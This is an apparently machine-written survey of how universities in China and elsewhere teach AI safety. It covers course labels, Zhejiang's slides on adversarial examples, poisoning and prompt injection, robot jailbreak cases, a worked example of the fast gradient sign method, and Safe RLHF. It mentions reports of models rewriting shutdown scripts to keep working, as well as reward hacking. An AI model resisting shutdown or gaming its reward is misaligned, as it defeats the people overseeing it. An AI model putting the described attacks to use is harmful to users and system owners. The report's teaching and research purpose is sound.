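# AI safety teaching at universities outside the English-speaking world

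## What counts as AI safety teaching, and what it is called

AI safety is the study and practice of preventing AI systems from causing serious harm through accident, misuse or loss of human control. Universities in China, continental Europe, India, Japan and Latin America teach it under several names, including AI security, alignment, trustworthy AI and responsible AI. Students often can't tell from a course's title whether they will spend the term attacking image classifiers, studying how companies train chatbots to behave, or reading data-protection law.

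### The harms

Some courses start with attacks on AI systems. One such attack is prompt injection, which means slipping instructions into material that a model reads. For example, a web page might contain a hidden line that gets an AI assistant to forward its user's emails. The subject also includes two older attacks, adversarial examples and data poisoning. An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong. Changing a few pixels, for instance, can make a classifier mistake a panda for a gibbon. Data poisoning is tampering with training data so that the resulting model misbehaves.

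Misuse means using an AI system to cause harm while it works as its makers built it, so the user doesn't have to break into it. For example, someone with no training in chemistry might ask a chatbot for help with a nerve agent. The *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), a non-binding document from TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, lists chemical weapons in the hands of non-experts among the risks of AI.

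An AI system can behave unreliably or unfairly even when no one means any harm. A program that ranks job applicants may mark women down because it was trained on past hiring decisions that were biased against women.

Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Courses once treated it as purely hypothetical. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) now cites industry reports that a few models, after a user ordered them to shut down, rewrote or disabled the shutdown script and continued their task.

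The classification of these harms changes over time. In 2024 TC260 listed the danger of AI seizing control from humans under "ethical risks", alongside discrimination and changing views on employment. In 2026 it listed models' refusal of user commands among their technical faults. A lecturer who based a course on the 2024 list would probably have put loss of control in the ethics unit.

### The labels

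AI security means protecting AI systems, their data and their users from deliberate attack. It overlaps with AI safety but does not cover all of it. A self-driving car that misreads a road sign has a safety problem whether the cause is fog or a prankster who altered the sign, but only the altered sign is also a security problem.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers, users or society intend. One standard technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that people prefer. In the usual version, people compare pairs of answers to the same question. A second model learns from those comparisons to predict which answer people will prefer, and the first model then trains with that prediction as its reward. The weakness is that people sometimes prefer a pleasing answer to a correct one, and the training then rewards the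 pleasing answer.

"Responsible AI" is a label for teaching that centres on fairness, privacy, explanation, accountability and law, sometimes with safety added. "Trustworthy AI" is used even more loosely. A graduate course of that name at Carnegie Mellon University in the United States covers data poisoning, models that memorise private data, and jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safety rules). China's committee instead uses the phrase for a set of principles it added when it revised its framework in 2025. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) notes that human control over AI systems comes first on the list.

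The account of the Carnegie Mellon course comes from *Beyond Prompting* (2026) by Phan, Kamioka and Nguyen, who teach at two universities in Tokyo. The paper compares nine offerings, six from abroad and three from Japan, and shows that a title is a poor guide to what counts as AI safety teaching. Stanford's "Introduction to AI Safety" has students analyse attacks and examine the inner workings of models. The University of Tokyo's "AI and Social Justice" covers hiring, policing, health care and welfare through lectures, workshops and a paper of five to ten pages. Both appear in the same table of AI safety education, although Phan and colleagues treat safety as distinct from ethics. They define safety education as learning to recognise common failures, plan simple tests for them and propose remedies. The Tokyo course is at best a borderline case under that definition, and its inclusion suggests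 that safety and ethics are hard to separate in real courses.

### One word for safety and security

Many languages use one word for both safety (protection against accidents) and security (protection against attackers), including Chinese *anquan* (安全), German *Sicherheit* and Spanish *seguridad*. Speakers distinguish the two meanings by context or by adding a qualifier. For example, *seguridad vial* is road safety and *seguridad informática* is computer security. But the name of a new subject doesn't make clear which meaning is intended, so *seguridad de la IA* could mean either AI safety or AI security.

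French uses the words *sûreté* and *sécurité* for safety and security, but which word means which depends on the field. In the nuclear field, the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Glossaire de sûreté* (2007), the French edition of its safety glossary, uses *sûreté* for safety and *sécurité* for security, as does a later glossary from the agency. French aviation does the reverse, using *sûreté* for keeping bombs and hijackers off aircraft and *sécurité* for preventing crashes. A French course title could follow either convention.

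China is the best-documented case. In *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, Sheehan (2024) explains that the Chinese word *anquan*, which can mean "safety" or "security", covers both the extreme risks that "AI safety" suggests in international debate and a much wider set of concerns, from the cybersecurity of models to the control of politically sensitive content. Some analysts therefore write "safety/security" when the Chinese is ambiguous.

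China's 2024 framework uses "safety" and "security" inconsistently, even though the committee supplied the English text itself. The title uses "Safety", while the opening principles put equal emphasis on "development and security". One heading reads "Safety and security risks", and a clause on emergencies lists "AI safety hazards" and "AI security threats" side by side, as if they were different things. The clause on training specialists calls for "AI safety talents", but the table at the end describes the same measure as training "talent in AI safety and security". A foreign reader would expect one sort of course from the clause alone and two from the table alone.

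The list covers a wider range of risks than either English word suggests. It includes adversarial attacks, poisoned data, bias, invented facts, criminal use and loss of control, as well as threats to "ideological security" and foreign export restrictions that could cut off the supply of chips.

Outside translators have split over whether the framework's title should say "safety" or "security". Xinhua's *China releases security governance framework concerning AI* (2024), which ran on the Chinese government's English site, uses "security". So does Mark's *China Publishes the AI Security Governance Framework* (2024), a law firm's note to clients. Either word is defensible. The committee's full English name is National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity, and the "security" in it translates the same word, *anquan*, that becomes "safety" on the framework's cover. China Daily's *Safety framework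 covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) reports that the committee also launched version 3.0 at a cybersecurity event. Five years before the first framework, a working group of the committee wrote TC260's *Artificial Intelligence Security Standardization White Paper (2019 Edition)* (2019). A translator's note in the English version, produced for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, says that *anquan* can mean either word and that the translation defaults to "security" in doubtful cases.

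Researchers also translate *anquan* inconsistently in the titles of their own papers. *Risk Analysis and Response Strategies of Large Language Models for Security Governance* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses "security" where the Chinese title has *anquan*, while *Construction of Safety Risk Assessment Framework for Generative Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Li, Qi and Fang) uses "safety". Qi Jiayin and Fang Binxing co-wrote both papers, which appeared in the same Chinese engineering journal.

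Other English versions use both "safety" and "security" for *anquan*. Chinese AI companies and research bodies drew up a set of voluntary commitments in 2025, and the reporter Wang Miao printed the Chinese and English texts together in *《中国人工智能安全承诺框架》发布* (2025). The single *anquan* in the Chinese title becomes "Security and Safety" in the English. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who translates Chinese writing on AI, joined the two words with a slash in ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. The Chinese original, *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), comes from CAICT, a government-affiliated telecommunications research academy. A promise to develop "responsible AI" (负责任的人工智能) also appears on its cover, so the report uses *anquan* as the heading even for a label that English speakers reserve for fairness and law.

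When a Chinese university lists a course called *rengong zhineng anquan* (人工智能安全), the English title mostly reflects whether someone chose to translate *anquan* as "safety" or "security", so the list of weekly topics is a better guide to what the course covers. In the sections that follow, "security" means protection against deliberate attack and "safety" is the wider term, except in titles that universities chose themselves.

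### The forms that teaching takes

A credit course is listed in a university's official catalogue and counts towards a degree. European universities usually measure its workload in ECTS credits. One credit usually represents 25 to 30 hours of work, including private reading, so a six-credit course takes roughly 150 to 180 hours.

A "seminar" may be part of a degree or carry no credit. Princeton's "AI Safety" is a seminar within the degree system, where students read and present papers. The Universities of Tokyo and Kyoto hold seminars on the ethics and governance of AI, which Phan and colleagues list as a series of talks and workshops without credit.

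A short intensive packs its teaching into days or weeks, but it is not necessarily a light course. The class that Phan and colleagues taught in Japan met for seven weeks in blocks of three and a half hours, and was equivalent to a normal fourteen-week semester course.

Open online courses admit anyone who registers. The important case here is NPTEL, India's publicly funded online course programme, where staff from the country's leading technical institutes teach.

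Finally, outside groups also run programmes. BlueDot Impact, a non-profit, takes cohorts through readings on alignment or governance with a mentor, and a university does not have to be involved. Student initiatives can fall between university teaching and these outside programmes. For example, students at the University of California, Berkeley teach an introduction to AI safety.

These forms are easy to confuse, particularly when an outside programme meets on a campus and uses the university's name in its publicity. Here, a university course is one that the university presents as its own teaching on a catalogue, department or staff page. This excludes reading groups that borrow a lecture room and outside cohorts that recruit on campus. NPTEL courses count because institute staff teach them, although enrolling online is not the same as having a place on a degree. If the only evidence that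 a programme carries credit comes from its organiser, this report attributes the claim to the organiser.

This report includes India because few Indians have English as a first language, even though the country's leading technical institutes teach in English. India is also a useful comparison. Lecturers in Delhi can assign English papers as they are, while those in Beijing or Bogotá have to decide which to translate and which to replace. When an Indian course differs from an American one, the language of instruction is therefore unlikely to be the reason.

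### What the public record misses

Outsiders learn about a course mainly from what its teacher or university puts online, and this material is incomplete everywhere. *Mapping the Emerging Curriculum for AI-Assisted Software Engineering via Syllabus Analysis* (2026), a study of American courses in a neighbouring field, lists the gaps: courses behind login systems, unpublished materials, pages that search engines do not index, and courses that use different terminology. It also cautions that course documents show what a teacher planned and wrote down, but not everything that happened in class or whether students learned anything. This applies equally to safety courses.

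When a syllabus is not public, researchers can ask the instructor for information, though this is slow. *Bridging Technical AI, Societal Impacts, and Workforce Competencies in AI Education* (2026) started from three courses in one degree programme and screened the titles of other courses for terms such as "machine learning" and "human-AI". It confirmed 16 courses, six of which had been mapped in depth by publication. The researchers also contacted instructors whose syllabi were not public, but had not yet validated that material. Searching for English title words would work less well outside the English-speaking world, because it would miss any course whose page exists only in Chinese, Japanese or Spanish.

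Public descriptions of courses can mislead. In the body of their paper, Phan and colleagues say that Princeton's seminar includes coding projects that replicate or extend technical safety research, but in their table they list only readings, presentations and a final talk, and rate its technical practice "limited". If careful readers can give two accounts of one well-known American course, a one-paragraph catalogue entry from a less visible university deserves some caution.

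A brief search for a count of AI safety courses by country found none, which is weak evidence that none exists. Phan and colleagues call their scan "illustrative rather than exhaustive". *Mapping AI Programs in the U.S* (2026) is the closest thing to a census. It used an automated tool to collect more than 350 undergraduate AI programmes from university websites, then examined the requirements of 66 majors and 87 minors. More than a third of the majors and just under a quarter of the minors required a course in AI ethics, but the paper did not count safety courses. Anyone counting safety courses across several languages would first have to decide whether to include both an *anquan* course on adversarial examples and a Tokyo course on social justice.

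## Chinese courses on attacking and defending AI models

Some Chinese universities teach AI safety as a branch of computer security. Students learn how someone could attack a model, then how its owner might protect it. Xi'an Jiaotong University has an undergraduate course on the subject but has published little beyond the title. Zhejiang University teaches it as a unit in a course on connected devices, and its slides for 2024, 2025 and 2026 are public.

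### Xi'an Jiaotong's undergraduate course

The Xi'an course is called 人工智能安全与对抗, roughly "AI Safety and Adversarial Attack and Defence". The last word, *duikang* (对抗), means "confrontation" and is also part of the Chinese term for "adversarial example". University entries for spring 2025 and spring 2026 confirm that the course is for undergraduates and that Lin Chenhao leads the teaching, but they give no syllabus, credits, hours or form of assessment.

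Lin's course probably spends much of its time on adversarial examples, but that is a guess from its title and his research. Xi'an Jiaotong University's *Research Field* page lists his interests in AI security as adversarial machine learning, AI-generated content and its detection, large models and AI testing. He belongs to the School of Cyber Science and Engineering, and the university's *Teaching Information* page says he also teaches data security and network security. From 2018 to 2020 he was a computer vision researcher at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, according to the university's *Education & Work Experience* page.

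### Zhejiang's AI unit

Ji Xiaoyu, a professor of electrical engineering at Zhejiang, teaches "Internet of Things Security", which covers cryptography, sensors, chips, software flaws and voice assistants as well as AI. Ji's *物联网安全 专题2：人工智能安全* (2024), or "Internet of Things Security, Topic 2: AI Security", is the earliest of the three public slide sets for the AI unit.

Ji opens by presenting AI as both useful and dangerous. It can detect fraudulent phone calls with up to 90% accuracy, but in 2023 fraudsters used it to cheat a businessman in Fuzhou out of 4.3 million yuan in ten minutes. Ji then explains how a classifier learns from labelled examples, so students don't need to know much about machine learning beforehand.

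The rest of the unit builds on three questions about a handwritten 8. The first, whether someone could label it as a 6 in the training data, introduces data poisoning. The second, whether added noise could make the model read it as a 6, introduces adversarial examples. The third, whether someone could work out the model's parameters or even its training data by querying it repeatedly, introduces model theft.

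Ji's first cases of poisoning involve older classifiers, where a little bad data can make the whole model less accurate. For example, an attacker sends ordinary emails from a blacklisted address. The spam filter marks them as spam because of the address, and at its next update it learns to classify ordinary emails as spam. Deep neural networks tolerate more bad data, but they can memorise it, which lets an attacker install a backdoor. In Ji's example, the attacker adds a small dot to some 6s and labels them as 1s. The trained model still classifies normal 6s correctly but classifies any 6 with the dot as a 1. Researchers used the same method to make a road-sign classifier mistake a stop sign with a yellow sticker for a speed limit sign. Backdoors also have a legitimate use. A company can plant one in its own model and later check whether a competitor's model responds to it, which would suggest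 copying.

With adversarial examples, the attacker changes only the input, not the model. Ji presents this as an optimisation problem. The attacker looks for an altered image that the classifier puts in a different class, while keeping its distance from the original below a limit so that people don't notice the change. Much of this part concerns attacks in the physical world, some of them from Ji's own research. Printed spectacle frames can fool face recognition, and a laser aimed at a camera can make a car's software mistake a red light for a green one. In an attack called Poltergeist, sound waves disturb the motion sensor that a camera uses to correct for shaking. The camera then corrects for movement that never happened, and the resulting blur makes the software miss objects, mislabel them or detect ones that aren't there.

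An attacker can steal a model by sending many inputs to an online service, recording the answers and training a substitute on them. This does not require breaking into the owner's servers. Ji cites research from 2016 that copied traditional classifiers with almost 100% accuracy. The attacker can also inspect the substitute freely, use it to design adversarial examples and try them on the original. Ji asks students why this sometimes fails.

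The same part covers two attacks on privacy. In one, the attacker starts with a random image and adjusts it until a face-recognition model identifies it with high confidence as a particular person, which can reveal what that person looks like. In the other, membership inference, the attacker works out whether a model was trained on a particular example, relying on models' predictions being more confident for training examples. If someone's medical record was used to train a model of a disease, an attacker who discovers this may infer that the person has the disease.

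Ji next applies these attacks to large language models and adds prompt injection. Ji uses that term broadly, to cover both malicious instructions that users type themselves and instructions hidden in documents. The classroom example is a chatbot instructed to correct spelling. One input makes it abandon the task and print the word "good". Another makes it reveal its hidden instructions, and a third gets it to assemble a forbidden phrase from separate pieces. Ji covers alignment in one line, on a slide about how companies train chatbots, explaining that the final stage of training aligns a model with human preferences and values and makes it safer, fairer and more lawful.

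Defences come last, and in 2024 they took up 11 of the 109 slides. An owner who suspects poisoning can remove odd-looking examples and retrain. Ji warns that attackers who know about this defence can make their poison look normal, and that it lowers accuracy even when nobody attacks. Against adversarial examples, the owner can train the model on them, screen inputs with a detector, or randomly resize and pad images to disrupt the attacker's changes. Ji calls this last approach fighting poison with poison. Hiding the model's confidence scores makes theft harder but doesn't prevent it. The outline of the large-model part lists protection as its third topic, but the slides don't give a defence against prompt injection in any of the three years.

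### What changed from 2024 to 2026

The 2025 slides are almost the same as the 2024 slides. Ji renamed one of the privacy attacks, labelled the Poltergeist pictures and added a link to a video on the security of self-driving cars.

The 2026 version has 121 slides, 12 more than before. Two of the new slides cover attacks on cameras, including those used for fire detection and medical diagnosis. The other ten are about robots that run on large models. In one case, attackers extracted a humanoid robot's hidden instructions, including its hardware details and the commands that move it. In another, they got around the robot's safety rules by making a harmful request sound harmless. They asked it to wave so that its hand touched the face of someone half a metre away, and the model produced commands to step forward and wave at face height. A printed patch measuring 57 by 43 centimetres made a robot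 pick up a knife when its task was to pick up a carrot.

Four of the ten robot slides cite papers that Ji co-wrote, so the unit seems to follow the research of Ji's laboratory. None of the 12 new slides adds a defence, so students in 2026 saw more ways to attack AI than students in 2024 did, but the same 11 slides on how to protect it.

### An adversarial example by hand

Among the attacks that Ji teaches is the fast gradient sign method, a quick way to make an adversarial example:

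x′ = x + ε·sign(∇L)

Here x is the original input and x′ is the altered one. L is the loss, which measures how wrong the model's answer is. The gradient, ∇L, shows how the loss would change if each part of the input increased slightly. The sign function keeps only the direction of that change, +1 or −1, and ε sets the size of the alteration. Every pixel therefore moves by the same small amount, in whichever direction increases the loss.

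Consider an invented classifier that looks at four pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1, and decides whether they show an 8 or a 6. It multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. A positive total means 8, and a negative total means 6. The weights are 2, −1, 3 and −2. An image of an 8 has the pixels 0.5, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6, so its score is:

(2 × 0.5) − (1 × 0.4) + (3 × 0.4) − (2 × 0.6) = 0.6

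The classifier correctly labels the image as an 8. The standard logistic formula, p = 1/(1 + e^(−score)), turns this score into a 65% probability that the image is an 8.

The loss for a true 8 is −ln p, and its gradient at each pixel is −(1 − p) times the pixel's weight. Since 1 − p is about 0.35, an attacker who chooses ε = 0.1 gets these values:

| Pixel | Weight | Original value | Gradient | Sign | Altered value |
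|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | −0.71 | −1 | 0.4 |
| 2 | −1 | 0.4 | 0.35 | +1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.4 | −1.06 | −1 | 0.3 |
| 4 | −2 | 0.6 | 0.71 | +1 | 0.7 |

The new score is 0.8 − 0.5 + 0.9 − 1.4 = −0.2. The classifier now outputs 6, and the probability of an 8 has dropped to 45%.

Random noise of the same strength would probably have failed, because only this one of the 16 ways to move four pixels up or down by 0.1 makes the score negative. Larger images are easier to attack because many small changes add up. The score falls by ε times the total size of the weights, so here it falls by 0.1 × 8 = 0.8. In an image of 28 by 28 pixels with weights of average size 1, an ε of 0.01 would lower the score by 7.84.

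Adversarial training responds by showing the model altered images with their correct labels. Ji gives the formula for the new loss, although the slides leave out the first J:

αJ(θ, x) + (1 − α)J(θ, x + ε·sign(∇J(θ, x)))

J is the ordinary loss, θ stands for the model's weights, and α sets how much the original image counts compared with the altered one. Suppose α is 0.5 and the model takes one training step of size 1 on the two versions of the 8. Its weights become roughly 2.20, −0.79, 3.15 and −1.70. The original image now scores 1.02 and the altered one 0.24, so the model classifies both as an 8.

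This protection takes more computing time, because each training step needs an extra gradient calculation to create the altered image. A stronger version in Ji's slides, projected gradient descent, builds the attack through repeated small moves, so ten moves need ten extra calculations per step. The protection also fails if the attacker raises ε to 0.15, which lowers the retrained classifier's score to −0.15 and makes it output 6 again.

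Adversarial training can also make a model worse at classifying ordinary images. A genuine 6 might have pixels of 0.4, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.7, the same as the altered 8. The original classifier would label it correctly, but the retrained one would label it an 8. Real images rarely match exactly, but the same conflict arises whenever an 8 and a 6 are so similar that small alterations can turn both into the same image. Ji lists drawbacks for the defences against poisoning but none for adversarial training.

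### Exams, experiments and related courses

The 2025 exam lasted two hours, and students could bring one sheet of notes. According to Ji's revision guide, students have to explain the three main attacks and compare them by the stage at which they happen, the attacker's aim and what the attacker must know. They also have to know the main threats to large language models. The guide covers protective methods in its sections on sensors, software and chips, but not in the section on AI.

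Students also do an open-ended experiment and present it individually. They have up to five minutes for a talk and demonstration and three for questions. According to a briefing for the June 2026 presentations, marks from the judges, Ji and a doctoral student, counted for 60% of the score and classmates' marks for 40%. Prizes included keyboards and hard drives. Students submitted their source code and could claim back expenses. The experiments were for the course as a whole, so some may have had nothing to do with AI.

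The *Courses* page of Ji's laboratory, USSLAB, also links to an interactive exercise on model theft and membership inference, in which students form a hypothesis and test it against measurements. The page gives the exercise the course code CS442 but doesn't name the teacher. USSLAB's *Wireless Networks Security and Privacy* (2026) describes a second Zhejiang course, which has one lecture on AI security. Each student also presents a research paper for ten minutes, and the teacher suggests 39 papers, many of them about robots and large models.

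ShanghaiTech University covers some of the same topics in a general course on cyber security. Xiao's lecture *Automotive & Adversarial Learning* covers both car security and attacks on machine learning. Researchers at Fudan University have written a textbook in the field, but that alone doesn't confirm that a course exists.

### Failures without an attacker

Attacks make good teaching material because students can measure the results. For example, they can check whether a classifier misreads an altered stop sign and record how large the alteration had to be. They can run many of the attacks on a small model, and for prompt injection they need only a chatbot. They also learn to ask what an attacker knows and wants and when the attack takes place, which helps them see what a defence would have to stop.

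Those questions don't help when there is no attacker. Suppose a company trains a delivery robot with rewards for speed, and the robot learns to push through crowds of pedestrians. Nobody poisoned its data, altered what its cameras saw or stole its model. Ji sorts attacks by the three classic aims of information security, which are confidentiality, integrity and availability. The robot meets all three, because its parameters are still secret, nobody has tampered with them, and it runs smoothly. Every threat that Ji lists under availability is an attack, although a generous reading of Ji's definition, running "normally and stably", could rule out knocking people over.

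The 2026 slides list bias as an attack on large models, under the heading "bias and unfairness attacks". An attacker could make a model biased on purpose, but bias often comes from ordinary training data. The slides also include plans to destroy humanity, but only as text that four chatbots produced after someone jailbroke them.

Ji would probably reply that the unit is deliberately narrow. In all three years, Ji tells students that reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards) also has security problems. Ji explains that the unit uses models that learn from labelled examples because they are the most widely studied and most representative case. It is also a single unit in a course about connected devices, so nobody would expect it to cover all of AI safety.

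A second reply is that studying attacks helps prevent accidents. Ji points out that a model may struggle with the complicated noise of real scenes because it learned only from its training set. Ji also gives adversarial training on Poltergeist's blurred pictures as one defence. A car whose software can cope with that blur may also cope better with a bumpy road.

Some of the related teaching does cover failures that involve no attacker. Xiao discusses the fatal Uber crash of 2018. The developers had not trained the self-driving car to react to pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, and the human operator was distracted. Judging by their titles, a few papers on USSLAB's reading list also deal with accidents, such as one on preventing robots from failing in unfamiliar situations. But students choose which papers to present, so a class might not cover these.

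These replies are convincing for accidents but much less so for wrong goals. The Uber car misjudged what was in front of it, and better training on such scenes could have helped. The delivery robot might recognise every pedestrian correctly and still push past them, so training on harder images wouldn't fix the problem. Badly chosen rewards are a particular danger in reinforcement learning, one of the areas Ji leaves out.

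The slides already outline RLHF. Without redesigning the unit, Ji could add one slide showing how RLHF can reward pleasing answers over correct ones, a problem that belongs to the alignment courses taught in Beijing.

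## Chinese courses on aligning large language models

Alignment courses address the problem that a model can do exactly what its training rewarded and still not do what people wanted, even when nobody is attacking it. Yaodong Yang and Yixin Zhu teach "Large Language Models and Alignment" at Peking University, and the course is cross-listed at Tsinghua University. Its syllabus isn't public, but Yang's group has published a great deal of research on alignment.

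### The Peking and Tsinghua course

Zhu's *Teaching* page describes the course in one line, dated August 2024. The course runs in autumn for graduate students and undergraduates in their later years. It covers the theory, algorithms and hardware of large language models, "accelerated computing, and more". Accelerated computing means running a model's calculations on specialised chips. Only the title mentions alignment, so students may spend much of the term learning how to build models and run them efficiently. Zhu's separate page for the course, *Large Language Models and Alignment*, contains only the title. Neither page gives the credits, weekly topics, readings or assessment.

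The course's code, 04632041, suggests that it belongs to Peking's AI degree. Zhu reserves a course with a similar code, 04632032, for the "Tong class", a programme in general AI. Yuanpei College's timetable for spring 2026 lists Yang's "Multi-Agent Systems" (04632034) as a three-credit restricted elective with 50 places for AI students. The alignment course is probably the same kind of elective.

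Peking and Tsinghua universities set up the Tong class in 2021 under the computer scientist Song-Chun Zhu. Peking runs its half at Yuanpei College and Tsinghua runs its half at its Department of Automation, according to Peking University's announcement of the programme, *最强联合PLUS！北大清华通用人工智能实验班开启！*. The curriculum is meant to be broad. Zhu argues in a recruitment article for the class that courses on a single fashionable topic can't train leaders in AI.

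The two teachers have different backgrounds. Yang works on reinforcement learning, game theory and systems with several interacting agents, according to Peking University's *Yaodong Yang* profile. Yixin Zhu also teaches computer vision, cognitive reasoning and a project course on testing the cognitive limits of AI.

### A short course in Beijing

The Beijing Institute of Mathematical Sciences and Applications (BIMSA) has published a much fuller outline for a much shorter course. Alexey Zaytsev, a machine-learning researcher, taught it in English from 16 to 25 April 2025. BIMSA's *Safety of Large Language Models* (2025) says it was for graduate students and technical professionals who already knew some machine learning and language processing. The course was scheduled for five morning sessions, about 12 hours in all. Tsinghua University's *Safety of Large Language Models* (2025) advertised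 the same course to its own students. Neither page mentions credit or assessment.

The first lecture introduced the transformer, the design behind most large language models, and explained how a model's performance changes with its size, data and computing power. The second covered training, in which a model first learns to predict words in a large body of text and developers then fine-tune it on examples of instructions and good responses. Zaytsev's outline also covers where safety problems enter, for example through contaminated data.

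The third lecture was about hallucinations, which are false or unsupported statements that a model presents as fact. Students learned to check answers against a database, or to ask a model the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. The fourth covered attacks, including data poisoning and "universal triggers", short strings of text that make a model misbehave on many inputs. This lecture overlaps with the Chinese security courses.

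BIMSA lists the fifth lecture as alternatives to the transformer in the overview, but as "Alignment of LLMs" in the detailed outline. The alignment version includes RLHF and constitutional AI, in which developers write down principles and a model's own judgements replace many of the human labels. It also covers the conflict between being helpful, harmless and honest. Even if Zaytsev gave this version, alignment took up only one lecture in five.

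### Wiener's warning

Other Chinese lecturers teach alignment as one session in a general course on language models. *第9讲 对齐* ("Lecture 9: Alignment") (Wang, Zi and Liu, 2026) starts with a 1960 warning by Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, that people had better be sure the purpose they give a machine is the one they really want. The slide misnames Wiener "Robert", but the warning is a good introduction because the problem it describes can arise without an attacker or a faulty machine.

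Chinese writers on alignment sometimes go back further, to Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics of 1942. The first law forbids a robot to harm people, and the second requires it to obey them unless that would break the first. The laws are a list of purposes to give a machine, and Wiener warned about what happens if such a list is wrong.

Wang and colleagues then divide the problem into intent, values and capability, and give an example of each. For intent, a model asked for a story about the environment shouldn't write about space travel. For values, a model giving relationship advice should encourage respect and not hatred. For capability, a model that writes good code needs something to stop people from using it to write viruses. The last example is closer to misuse than to alignment as this report defines it.

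The technology ethicist Yan Hongxiu gave the eighth lecture, *Alignment and AI Safety*, of the course CS2916 at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Yan also uses Wiener's 1960 article, but pairs it with a passage from his book *The Human Use of Human Beings*. In it, Wiener worries that a person restricted to repeating one function forever would not even make a good ant, let alone a good human being. Yan asks students what people are doing on the road to alignment, and brings in the accelerationist philosopher Nick Land and an episode of the television series *Love, Death & Robots*. Students in China could therefore encounter Wiener either as the source of an engineering problem or as a critic of automation, depending on the course.

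### The RICE principles

Yang's group organises the subject around four goals: robustness, interpretability, controllability and ethicality, or RICE. They come from Ji, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *AI Alignment*, a survey by 24 researchers, most of them at Peking. The group published a condensed Chinese version the following year, Ji, Qiu and colleagues' *Theories, Techniques, and Evaluation of AI Alignment* (2024), which defines the goals as follows:

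- **Robustness** means that a system keeps behaving as intended in unfamiliar situations and under attack. A model that refuses a harmful request but gives in to a jailbreak isn't robust.
- **Interpretability** means that people can understand the reasoning inside a system. This matters because a dishonest system could pass tests that look only at its behaviour.
- **Controllability** means that people can supervise and correct a system, and that it doesn't resist being shut down or given new goals.
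- **Ethicality** means that a system respects human norms, for example by not showing bias against particular groups.

RICE combines topics that other universities teach in separate courses. Robustness includes most of what Zhejiang teaches about adversarial examples, and ethicality includes fairness, which is usually taught under responsible AI.

Ji and colleagues distinguish "forward alignment", training a system to behave well, from "backward alignment", checking the result and governing its use. Findings from the checks change the requirements for the next round of training.

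The survey also names failures that involve no attacker. One is reward hacking, where a system earns a high score without doing what the score was supposed to measure. The delivery robot that pushes past pedestrians would be an example. Another is goal misgeneralisation, where a system learns the wrong goal even though the reward was right. In the video game CoinRun, a program trained to collect a coin often ran to the end of the level after researchers moved the coin. It could still play the game well but was pursuing a different goal.

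### Safe RLHF

RLHF usually gives each answer a single score. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) argue that this confuses the people who compare answers, because the more helpful of two answers can also be the more harmful. They give the example of two answers to the question "How to become a serial killer", where one refuses and explains the legal risks, while the other is more complete and better organised, and so more helpful in a narrow sense.

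The researchers, all from Peking, asked for two separate judgements. They took this approach from BeaverTails, a dataset that Yang's group had built. Workers first check a question and its answer against 14 categories of harm, and mark the pair as safe only if it poses no risk in any of them. They then compare two answers to the same prompt, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.

One model learns from the helpfulness comparisons to give each answer a reward, R. A second model learns from the harmlessness comparisons and the safety labels to give it a cost, C, which should be positive for harmful answers and negative for harmless ones. Training then tries to solve this problem:

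maximise E[R(y, x)] subject to E[C(y, x)] + d ≤ 0

Here x is a prompt, y is the model's answer, and E is the average over prompts and answers. The developers choose d. The average cost has to be −d or lower, so a larger d makes the limit stricter.

Consider an invented case in which someone asks how to get into a locked flat, and the model has three possible answers:

| Answer | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
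| A: how to pick the lock without the neighbours noticing | 5 | 2 |
| B: how to find a locksmith and prove that you live there | 3 | −1 |
| C: a refusal | 0 | −3 |

Suppose the model must always give the same answer. Without a limit, it gives A, which has the highest reward. With d = 0, the cost can't be above 0, which rules out A, so the model gives B. With d = 2, the cost can't be above −2, and only the refusal is left. The stricter limit is safer by this measure, but people who have locked themselves out get no help.

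During training, Dai and colleagues turn the limit into a penalty, so that the model maximises R − λC. The multiplier λ rises when the average cost is over the limit and falls when the cost is below it. In the example, A wins when λ is 0. When λ is 1, the three answers score 3, 4 and 3, so B wins. When λ is 2, they score 1, 5 and 6, so the refusal wins. Reward shaping, an older method, uses a fixed weight that developers have to guess in advance.

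A limit on the average cost still allows some harmful answers. Dai and colleagues would have preferred to keep the cost of every answer at or below 0, but reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that. With d = 0, a model could give A a third of the time and B the rest. Its average cost would be exactly 0 and its average reward would be about 3.7, which is higher than if it always gave B, but it would help a third of the burglars who asked. Setting d = 1 prevents this in the example, because the best permitted choice is then to give B every time.

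Dai and colleagues tested the method on Alpaca-7B, a small open model that produced both harmless and harmful answers. They trained it for three rounds, and from the second round researchers also attacked the model and added prompts that exposed new weaknesses. Human evaluators found the final model both more helpful and less harmful than the original. This is good evidence that the two aims can improve together, but only for a small model from 2023.

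### What came after

Yang's group revised its survey in February 2024 and published the Chinese version that July. The Peking University International S&T Innovation Center now presents RICE, BeaverTails and Safe RLHF as achievements of Yang's team on its *LLM Safety Alignment Center* page, which is for a project in Shanghai.

Later papers have kept the limit on harm and tried to make it more reliable. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) objects that Safe RLHF doesn't formally guarantee how likely the trained model is to respect the limit. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) doesn't use a separate reward model, and proves that its training method converges on the best permitted solution. It also allows for conversations that continue indefinitely.

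A method that ends with a safe model may still try out harmful versions during training. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) therefore requires every version run during training to stay within the limits, including those used only to collect feedback. A course teaching Safe RLHF today could present the 2023 method first and then use these papers to show which problems it left unsolved.

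### Is the survey a textbook?

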